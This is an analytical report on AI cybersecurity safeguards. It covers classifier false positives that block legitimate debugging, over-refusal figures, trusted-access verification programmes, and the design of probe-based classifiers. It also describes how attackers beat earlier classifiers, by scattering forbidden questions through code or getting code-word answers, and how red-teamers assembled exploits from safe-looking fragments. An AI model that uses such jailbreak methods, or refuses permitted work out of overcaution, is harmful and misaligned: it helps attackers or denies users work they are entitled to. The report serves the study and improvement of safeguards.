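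Some of them had been enforcing a rule that Anthropic dropped. Fable 5.1 lets anyone search source code for vulnerabilities. It still blocks searches of compiled programs, which Anthropic considers more useful to attackers, since they often have no access to the source code. Anthropic has not said how much of the 60% came from this change. If a share p of the old interventions were on searches that are now allowed, and the rest fell by a share r, then

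(1 − p)(1 − r) = 0.4

If p was 20%, the other interventions fell by half. If p was 40%, they fell by only a third.

The July patch had increased false positives in routine coding and debugging, so if Anthropic measured the 60% drop against the patched Fable 5, part of it only reverses that increase. According to the system card, Fable 5.1 produces significantly fewer false positives than Fable 5 did at launch, before the patch.

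There is better evidence that the classifier also became more accurate. Anthropic had a language model pick out the purely defensive sessions from a sample of security-related sessions with Opus 4.7 and 4.8. Fable 5.1's safeguards blocked significantly fewer of these than Fable 5's did, though still more than Opus 5's did. The defensive work included secure coding and repairing known flaws, which Anthropic's policy already allowed in July. Permitting vulnerability searches therefore can't easily explain the improvement, unless many of the sessions also included them.

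Anthropic tested in two ways whether the classifiers still blocked harmful requests. On a fixed collection of harmful cyber examples, Fable 5.1's classifiers scored at the top of the scale. Anthropic then ran an automated attacker against Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 on the same tasks, which included writing ransomware and stealing data. The attacker could send 400 requests per attempt, was told when a classifier had blocked it, and could go back to an earlier point and try something else. After eight runs per model, Anthropic judged Fable 5.1 "comparably robust" to Fable 5.

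This nearly meets the test, but the attacks may not have been entirely new to the classifiers, because Anthropic had trained them partly on attacks from its own automated attackers. The outside testers described in the previous section were more independent, and they got no complete exploit from Fable 5.1 alone.

The policy change also affected what counted as a successful attack. Trajectory Labs reported 11 possible breaks, and Anthropic dismissed one because the model had only found and repaired a flaw, which is now allowed. Gray Swan's attacker got Fable 5.1 to identify known flaws in code files and sometimes to write inputs that demonstrated them. Anthropic permits that as well. So Anthropic's conclusion that the safeguards held up is based on a narrower definition of harm than it used in July.

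The same system card has results for the models without their classifiers, on harmful and harmless requests from 16 subject areas in seven languages. These results show how safety training and the system prompt affect how often the models answer harmful requests and refuse harmless ones.

| Setting | Model | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests handled safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| API, no system prompt | Fable 5 | 0.01% | 96.94% |
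| API, no system prompt | Fable 5.1 | 0% | 94.67% |
| Claude.ai | Fable 5 | 0.59% | 99.54% |
| Claude.ai | Fable 5.1 | 0.34% | 99.53% |

On the API, Fable 5.1 did not reduce false positives without weakening safety. Fable 5 already refused almost no harmless requests, so there was little room to improve, and the share of harmful requests handled safely fell by more than two percentage points. On Claude.ai, where the prompt includes Anthropic's standing instructions, refusals of harmless requests fell by about 40% with no measurable loss of safety. The test used single, direct harmful requests, so it doesn't show how either model resists jailbreaks, and it did not focus on coding.

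### Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra

Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026. In early testing on Claude.ai, Claude Code and Cowork, there were about 55% fewer blocks than with Fable 5.1, according to *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026). Cybersecurity blocks fell by about 60% and biology blocks by about 40%. If nearly all blocks were in those two subjects, cybersecurity must have accounted for roughly three-quarters of them before the change (0.75 × 60 + 0.25 × 40 = 55).

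Fable 5.2 keeps the main prohibitions, which cover attack testing, writing exploits and most biology research. A large change of policy therefore seems a less likely explanation than it was for Fable 5.1. But the figures count all blocks, not just mistaken ones, so they cannot rule out a higher threshold for blocking. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before.

A filter that catches the same share of attacks protects less when the model behind it is stronger, because an attacker who gets past it gets more help. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports that Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of a set of known vulnerabilities, compared with 78.3% for Mythos 5.1.

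False positives are less frequent than they were in September, but each one now sets a programmer back more, because Fable has improved at coding while requests flagged for cybersecurity still go to Opus 4.8. Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% on the coding benchmark FrontierCode 2.0, up from 32.4% for Fable 5.1.

One comparison suggests that the safeguards now reduce performance only slightly in scientific computing. On Terminal-Bench-Science, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2, which has the same weights, scored 75.3%. This benchmark doesn't test debugging, but running Mercor's debugging tasks on both models would show how much of July's loss remains.

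In OpenAI's tests, GPT-6 Astra refused more cybersecurity jailbreaks and fewer harmless requests than its predecessors. But the jailbreaks may have been better suited to attacking those earlier models, so the results may not show how Astra handles new attacks. OpenAI also tested the harmless requests without its system-level safeguards. The results are therefore good evidence that the model is better trained, but weak evidence about how the deployed system performs.

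### Classifiers that use the model's internal activity

The improved weapons classifiers come from *Constitutional Classifiers++*, in which Cunningham and colleagues first looked for weaknesses in the 2025 design, which checked requests and answers separately. Some attackers broke a forbidden question into pieces and scattered them through harmless material, such as the functions of a program. Others had the model answer in code words, so the answer seemed harmless when checked without the request.

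The researchers replaced the request checker with an exchange classifier, which reads each part of the answer together with the conversation that led to it. Code words are easier to recognise in context. But this design needed 50% more computing power than the old one, so they looked for a first screening step that would need little computation.

They settled on a linear probe, which uses numbers that the main model has already calculated. As a model writes each token, it produces a long list of internal values called activations. The probe multiplies each one by a learned weight and adds up the results:

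z = w · a + b

Here, a is the list of activations, w is the list of weights, and b is a constant. A higher z means the exchange looks more harmful. For a model with 27 billion parameters, a probe of this kind takes about 377,000 calculations per token, while a small separate classifier takes about 8 billion.

Two features of the training reduce false positives. The researchers averaged z over 16 tokens, so that one alarming word would not be enough to flag an answer. They also penalised errors most heavily where the probe rated harm most likely, so giving a harmless answer a high probability of harm incurred a large penalty.

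When the probe's score passes a threshold, a second classifier, based on Claude Haiku 4.5, reads the exchange. The system then combines the two scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

The combination works better than either part alone because the two tend to make different mistakes. Since a flag from the probe only triggers a second check, the probe can be sensitive without annoying users. Anthropic tested the system for a month on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 without affecting users. The probe flagged about 5.5% of the traffic, and the full system would have refused 0.05%, so the second stage cleared about 99% of what the probe flagged.

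In the next table, a serious breach is an attack that got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

| System | Real traffic refused | Serious breaches per million attack requests | Computing cost (old design = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old design | 0.073% | 18.7 | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 0.038% | 8.9 | 150 |
| Two stages, no probe | 0.036% | 8.8 | 28 |
| Two stages with probe | 0.050% | 5.1 | 3.5 |

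Cunningham and colleagues' final system has a refusal rate of 0.05%, about a third lower than the 0.073% they measured for the old design. This is a fairer comparison than the one they make with the 0.38% in the 2025 paper, which implies a drop of 87%. The final system refuses slightly more than the two intermediate ones, and its biggest advantage is that it needs less compute.

The evidence on attacks is encouraging but limited. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the final system, made about 198,000 requests and found one serious breach. At the old design's rate, the expected number would have been three or four, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. Pooling the three newer systems gives a firmer result, with 8 breaches in 993,000 requests against 13 in 695,000 for the old design. The testers attacked each system directly, so this evidence comes closer to the test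 than the evidence for Fable does. But it doesn't prove that the systems can withstand experts. Some experts working outside the bounty programme with automated tools found universal jailbreaks of a version of the two-stage system that lacked the probe.

All these classifiers screened for content about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and the published results include no test on debugging or security work. Error rates are unlikely to be the same for that work, because programmers routinely write inputs that crash their own programs, while few people need anything like a weapons recipe for their jobs. Even among scientific requests, the probe flagged harmless ones more often than the separate classifiers did.

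Anthropic modelled Fable 5.1's cyber safeguards on this design. A probe sends anything that looks related to cybersecurity to a trained language model, which helps decide whether to block it. The drop in blocked defensive coding suggests that such a system can be made more precise for programmers, but Anthropic changed the rules at the same time, so it is unclear how much of the drop came from the two-stage design.

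*Beyond the Prompt* did include coding problems. Besides the prompt-based defences discussed earlier, Hazimeh and colleagues tested a detector of their own, ReFuse, on diffusion models. It has two probes. One reads the activations for the user's request, and the other reads those for the blanks where the answer will go, before the model has filled any of them in. ReFuse takes a weighted average of the two scores and blocks the request if the average reaches a threshold. These are the results for LLaDA-8B:

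| Defence | Attack success rate | Refusals on XSTest |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.29% | 12.22% |
| Request probe alone | 11.27% | 12.22% |
| Block if either probe flags | 3.74% | 20.00% |
| ReFuse | 3.31% | 15.56% |

The request probe stopped most attacks without adding any refusals on XSTest's harmless questions. Adding the second probe stopped more attacks but also led to refusals of some harmless requests. Averaging the two probes' scores stopped more attacks and refused fewer harmless requests than blocking whenever either probe flagged a problem. On Dream-7B, averaging again stopped more attacks, but it refused slightly more harmless questions than blocking on either probe's flag (33.33% compared with 32.78%).

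ReFuse refused none of the short Python problems on any of the three models tested. As with the prompt-based defences, this is weak evidence about how it handles security work. The researchers trained the probes on plain harmful requests, so the training data did not include the jailbreaks used in the test. However, those jailbreaks were established methods, not ones designed specifically to defeat ReFuse.

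### Reasons instead of stock refusals

In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim train a model on the reasons for refusing and leave out the stock apology. Their method nearly doubled the share of harmless XSTest questions that Llama-3.1-8B answered, with little loss of safety. They also report comparable resistance to jailbreaks. The benefit appeared even when they put example answers in the prompt without training the model, which makes the method easy to try.

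The tests included harmless questions containing "kill", a common word in programming, but did not measure whether the models could repair code or analyse an attack. The method also acts on the model's own refusals, so it would not have prevented the July patch's false positives, which came from a classifier.

### Partial answers

OpenAI introduced safe completions with GPT-5 in 2025. Earlier safety training mostly taught a model to decide whether to answer or refuse a request. With safe completions, OpenAI grades the answer, penalising dangerous detail and rewarding help that leaves it out. For the program that crashes on a long name, the model might explain the error and correct the line but leave out the input that triggers the crash.

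That partial answer would not count as a refusal, although the programmer still couldn't confirm the repair. A falling refusal rate can therefore exaggerate how much more useful the model has become. Counting finished repairs, as Li and colleagues did with their Java programs, would avoid this problem. OpenAI trained GPT-5.3-Codex to give partial answers, but the error rates it published for that model are for the classifiers, so they do not show how many repairs those answers completed.

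Partial answers can also reveal too much. When Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 without its classifiers, the model sometimes refused the explicit request but then gave related practical details. In one case it declined to name a dose for an injection but described how to make the injection safer. Anthropic's graders deliberately marked such answers strictly, and many of the answers discouraged drug use. In security work, an attacker can collect several safe-looking pieces and have a weaker model assemble them, as Trajectory Labs did in three of its four successful sessions.

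### Judging a request by its technical content

Of the four technical routes, only one was designed specifically for security work. Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, argue that developers should judge what a request would technically produce and give little weight to the user's stated purpose. They propose five criteria:

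- how much the answer would contribute to an attack
- how much harm the attack could do
- how technically difficult the work is
- how much the answer would help defenders
- how often legitimate users are likely to ask for it

Fixing the line of code that crashes on a long name would do well on these criteria, because the fix helps defenders and programmers routinely need such repairs. A working exploit for the same flaw would contribute far more to an attack, and far fewer people have a legitimate need for one. A model developer can then decide how much defensive benefit justifies a risk, and adjust that balance openly.

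Refusals can depend on how a request is worded, a problem that recurs in the evidence and that this approach would address. Gemma produced far fewer usable repairs when the user claimed permission or used security terms than when the request did neither, although the code was the same. A filter that looked only at the content would treat all three requests alike, so an attacker would gain nothing by inventing a good reason.

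Linder and colleagues use the framework to resolve inconsistencies in how current leading models treat security requests. The framework is a way to write and audit a policy, so a developer would still have to train a classifier to apply that policy, then measure the classifier's false positives on real debugging sessions and the share of new attacks it catches.

The content of a request also cannot always separate attackers from defenders. Anthropic's rule for Fable 5.1 depends on whether the user supplies source code or a compiled program, not on what the user claims to be doing, which is close to what Linder and colleagues recommend. It works well for a company's private software, because outsiders rarely have the source code. But anyone can download the source code of open-source software, which the Amazon researchers used, so having it does not distinguish a maintainer from an attacker.

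## Does verifying users solve the problem?

Verification helps people who regularly do security work and can prove it. It helps much less when a classifier mistakenly blocks a programmer's debugging, because OpenAI and Anthropic built their verification programmes for security work and say that ordinary coding shouldn't need them. Applicants give up some time and privacy, and may still have requests blocked after they're approved.

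### Why a check counts for more than a claim

If a defender and an attacker can send the same request, reading it more carefully won't show which of them sent it, but information about the sender might. The easiest place to get that information is the prompt, but an attacker can type "I am authorised to test this system" as easily as a real tester can. In the student competition, prompts containing such claims were refused more often than those without them.

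Bayes' rule gives the value of a piece of evidence:

odds of harm afterwards = odds of harm before × (share of attackers who have the evidence / share of defenders who have it)

If half of attackers and half of defenders say they have permission, the claim doesn't help tell them apart. Suppose instead that the developer checks identity and work history outside the conversation, and that 2% of attackers pass but 80% of defenders do. Attackers are then 40 times less likely than defenders to be approved, so harmful requests are about 40 times rarer among approved users.

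This lets a developer loosen the safeguards. The hypothetical classifier from the section on thresholds blocked everything scoring above 46, on the assumption that one request in 10,000 was harmful. Among approved users, about one request in 400,000 would be harmful. A developer who gave misses and false positives the same relative weight as before could raise the threshold to about 53.5. The classifier would then flag 0.04% of harmless requests instead of 0.5%, and would still catch 94% of openly harmful ones.

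However, checking a user's identity once doesn't show who owns the servers they ask about later. OpenAI therefore requires approved users to agree to work only on systems that they own or have explicit permission to test. A dishonest user can break this agreement, but OpenAI at least knows which account to close.

### OpenAI's Daybreak

OpenAI started Trusted Access for Cyber as a pilot in February 2026 and now runs it under the name Daybreak. Its two main tiers, Blue and Red, both offer "reduced refusals", meaning looser safeguards, but on different models.

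| Access | Who can get it | Intended work | Models with reduced refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Everyone | Secure code review, patching | None |
| Daybreak Blue | Adults applying as individuals, organisations, governments | Malware analysis, incident response, checking patches | GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and some earlier models |
| Daybreak Red | Approved businesses | Authorised attack testing, vulnerability research | The same, plus GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-5.6 Cyber |
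| GPT-6 Cyber | Red organisations with a further approval | Finding exploitable flaws and confirming that they are real | GPT-6 Cyber |

Individuals must have a paid plan, pass an identity check and use a physical security key (a small device that proves who is signing in). Organisations may have to describe their security work and the tasks they want to do.

Blue does not loosen the safeguards on OpenAI's strongest general model, GPT-6.2 Astra. For the earlier GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI advises Blue users either to accept the standard safeguards or to switch to GPT-6 Sol or Luna, and says it is working on extending reduced refusals to these users. A verified individual therefore has much the same choice as a user who runs into a fallback, between the strongest model with interruptions and another model with fewer.

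Blue also unlocks very little high-risk work. *Access Restricted to Vetted Partners* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol answered 1.5% of high-risk cyber requests with standard safeguards and about 2% with Blue, while the specialised GPT-5.5-Cyber answered 57.3%. A researcher who needs working exploits therefore gains almost nothing from Blue. The tier is meant for defensive tasks, and this test doesn't measure how many more of those it allows.

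OpenAI bars even approved users from stealing data, creating or deploying malware, and running destructive tests. It also bars them from passing their access on to customers, whom it has not checked.

### Anthropic's programmes

Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program had a single level of access until October 2026, when the company divided it into three.

| Tier | Who may apply | What it unlocks | User limit |
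|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Organisations, and individuals on paid plans | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming vulnerabilities | None by default |
| Red Team Access | Organisations | Authorised attack testing, writing exploits, building offensive tools | 75 |
| Specialized Access | Organisations that test critical systems | Attack testing of power grids, flight systems or bank transfer networks | 25 |

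Applicants for Defense Access verify their identity, describe their security work and, if they are organisations, confirm that they have certain account protections. Anthropic asks much more of Red Team applicants, including devices that the organisation controls and background checks on staff. A small testing firm without a recognised accreditation can still qualify if it has been registered for a year, employs at least two certified testers, and supplies a recent test report, contract or client reference. Anthropic reviews every Specialized application with the US government.

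All three tiers include Claude Mythos 5.2, the less restricted counterpart of Fable 5.2. Anthropic is more generous here than OpenAI, because an independent researcher can get its strongest public model with looser safeguards. This access also partly addresses Katie Moussouris's complaint in July that most defenders affected by the Fable patch would never qualify for Mythos. The programme doesn't list Fable, so approved users have to switch to Mythos to benefit.

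Anthropic forbids some things in every tier, including mass destruction of data, denial-of-service attacks, extortion and any request with a stated malicious purpose. A stated purpose can therefore count against an approved user, but users can't skip verification by stating a legitimate purpose.

Approval for cybersecurity work leaves the biology safeguards in place, so biologists need a separate form of access. In August 2026, Anthropic still limited researchers in biology and chemistry to Opus-class models while it built an access programme with the US government, according to its *Expanding support for scientists*. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reported that by September the company's trusted access programmes offered Mythos 5.1 with safeguards designed to support the life sciences as well as cybersecurity. That could help scientists in the fields where LatchBio found that Fable 5.1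 refused nearly everything.

### What approval costs

Anthropic's Red Team reviews are taking longer than their two-week target because of high demand, though applicants who qualify for a lower tier can use it while they wait. Specialized reviews have no target time. Users who reach Claude through another company's cloud service wait about five more business days for access to Mythos. An incident response team that applies after a break-in may get access too late, so the programmes are most useful to those who join before they need them.

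Anthropic accepts only original, physical government documents and may ask for a live selfie. Its contractor Persona holds the images, and Anthropic promises in *Identity verification on Claude* not to train models on them. OpenAI's security key has to be a separate device, not a passkey stored on a phone. Someone who loses every sign-in method and recovery key may lose their account permanently.

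Both companies also want to keep customers' data. Anthropic says it needs the data to detect misuse, and by default it requires human review of automated safety flags. It makes an exception for organisations that already have a retention exemption for Fable or Mythos, and plans to let some others store the data in cloud systems they control. OpenAI doesn't include zero data retention with Daybreak approval, so customers have to arrange it separately. For a company whose contracts forbid outside copies of its code, data retention could matter more than the wait.

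Some applicants can't get access, whatever they provide. OpenAI doesn't offer Daybreak in every region. Anthropic considers whether a country's laws could force an organisation to hand over its access, and is more cautious with organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. If someone fails OpenAI's identity check, support staff can't override the decision or explain the checks behind it. OpenAI also removed some individuals' Blue access after finding a fault in its own verification process. It apologised and invited them to reapply, but didn't guarantee approval.

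Approved users can still be blocked. Anthropic warns that its classifiers may stop permitted security work, and OpenAI's may do so when a request looks like offensive security work or is too ambiguous. Some interruptions come from settings. The Daybreak switch in the Codex app is off by default, and in Anthropic's developer console an administrator has to assign access to a workspace. If a Red Team organisation exceeds its user limit there, all its workspaces lose access until it is back within the limit.

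### One developer's experience

techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026) is an angry account by a senior product engineer who asked Claude Code to look for easy security improvements in his own product. It found a flaw that needed a one-line fix. He told it to go ahead, and a safeguard stopped the work.

He knew about the verification programme but objected to waiting several business days, showing identity documents and giving up data retention exemptions with no guarantee of approval. He doesn't say that he applied. Instead, he used GLM 5.3, an open-weight model hosted in the EU, to demonstrate the flaw, help fix it and confirm that the fix worked.

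His account involves two kinds of work. Anthropic says nobody needs approval to patch known issues, so the block on the one-line fix was probably a false positive, and the right remedy would be a more accurate classifier. But techtipsy also wants to adapt published exploits to test whether they work against his services. That is close to confirming vulnerabilities, which Defense Access covers, so Anthropic intended verification as the remedy for this kind of work.

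Some of his objections are weaker than they sound. Anthropic's target fell from seven business days in October to two days by early December, and organisations with an exemption for Fable or Mythos can keep it. His complaint about having to prove his identity before repairing his own product is harder to answer. One post can't show how many developers have the same experience, or how many of them give up on applying.

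### Who is left out

Early in the pilot, OpenAI said it wanted very few users to need trusted access. It acknowledged that joining wouldn't suit everyone, and gave this as a reason for planning to move away from checks on whole accounts. Anthropic likewise tells people doing everyday secure development that they don't need its programme. Both positions depend on the classifiers becoming accurate enough not to interfere with ordinary work.

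A programmer who is interrupted only occasionally has little reason to apply for verification. Suppose an application takes an hour and each mistaken fallback wastes five minutes. Applying saves time only after twelve mistakes, which at one a month takes a year. A patch that delays many programmers by a few minutes each can therefore waste a lot of time in total without leading many of them to apply. Some may also not realise they qualify, because they think of a crash as a bug rather than a security problem.

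Employers can solve part of this. When Anthropic approves a company on its Team plan, every user gets Defense Access, including programmers who would never have applied. But an account owner has to apply, and the company has to meet the security requirements. From 15 December 2026 these will include using sign-in methods that resist phishing and no longer using long-lived API keys, the codes that let software use a model. OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* likewise tells ordinary members of an organisation to ask its owner to apply.

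Students have fewer options. Neither company's individual route includes attack testing, which many security students want to learn. OpenAI rejects anyone under 18, and Anthropic doesn't accept student cards as identification. An adult student with a passport and a paid plan can apply for Defense Access, but has to describe security work they may not have started. A university can apply as an organisation, which would probably suit a class or a competition team better.

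Independent maintainers of open-source software are in a better position than students, because Anthropic names them as eligible for Defense Access. O'Shei (2026), in *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk*, accepts that restricting the strongest models gives defenders a head start, but objects that large companies get it while the open-source projects they depend on have no corporate security budget and may face a flood of flaws found by machines. By then, OpenAI had used an automated system to find and patch hundreds of flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system.

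OpenAI has responded mostly with money. It offered $10 million in credits for defensive work in February, and in September committed $1 billion to subsidised access, training and support for organisations that protect essential services, as OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* describes. Open-source maintainers can also ask for help through OpenAI's *Apply for Daybreak access credits*, though the company doesn't guarantee it. Credits solve the problem of price, but a maintainer working alone still can't apply for Red or GPT-6 Cyber, so O'Shei's criticism applies more strongly to the most capable models than to the lower tiers.

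### Stolen and misused accounts

Attackers who can't pass a check may try to steal the account of someone who has passed it. Suppose stolen accounts let in another 8 of every 100 attackers in the earlier example. Then 10 get through instead of 2, so approval makes harmful requests only 8 times rarer instead of 40 times. The developer would then have to tighten the safeguards again for every honest user in the programme.

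Many of the burdensome requirements are there to prevent the use of stolen credentials. A thief can't copy a physical security key from a distance, and an API key that expires after seven days is useful for a week at most. With such keys, the activist who ran a month-long hacking campaign on stolen ones would have had to keep stealing more. For GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI also accepts API requests only from internet addresses on an approved list. These measures don't help if an intruder controls an approved user's computer and can work through it while the user is signed in.

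An approved user can also turn dishonest, or go beyond what a client has authorised. Background checks and limits on the number of approved users make this less likely, while monitoring and retained data make it easier to detect. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at any time. According to *GPT‑6 Cyber*, OpenAI trained that model to stay within the scope that researchers set. This should keep it out of neighbouring systems during an honest test, but a dishonest user can set a scope that includes the victim's systems.
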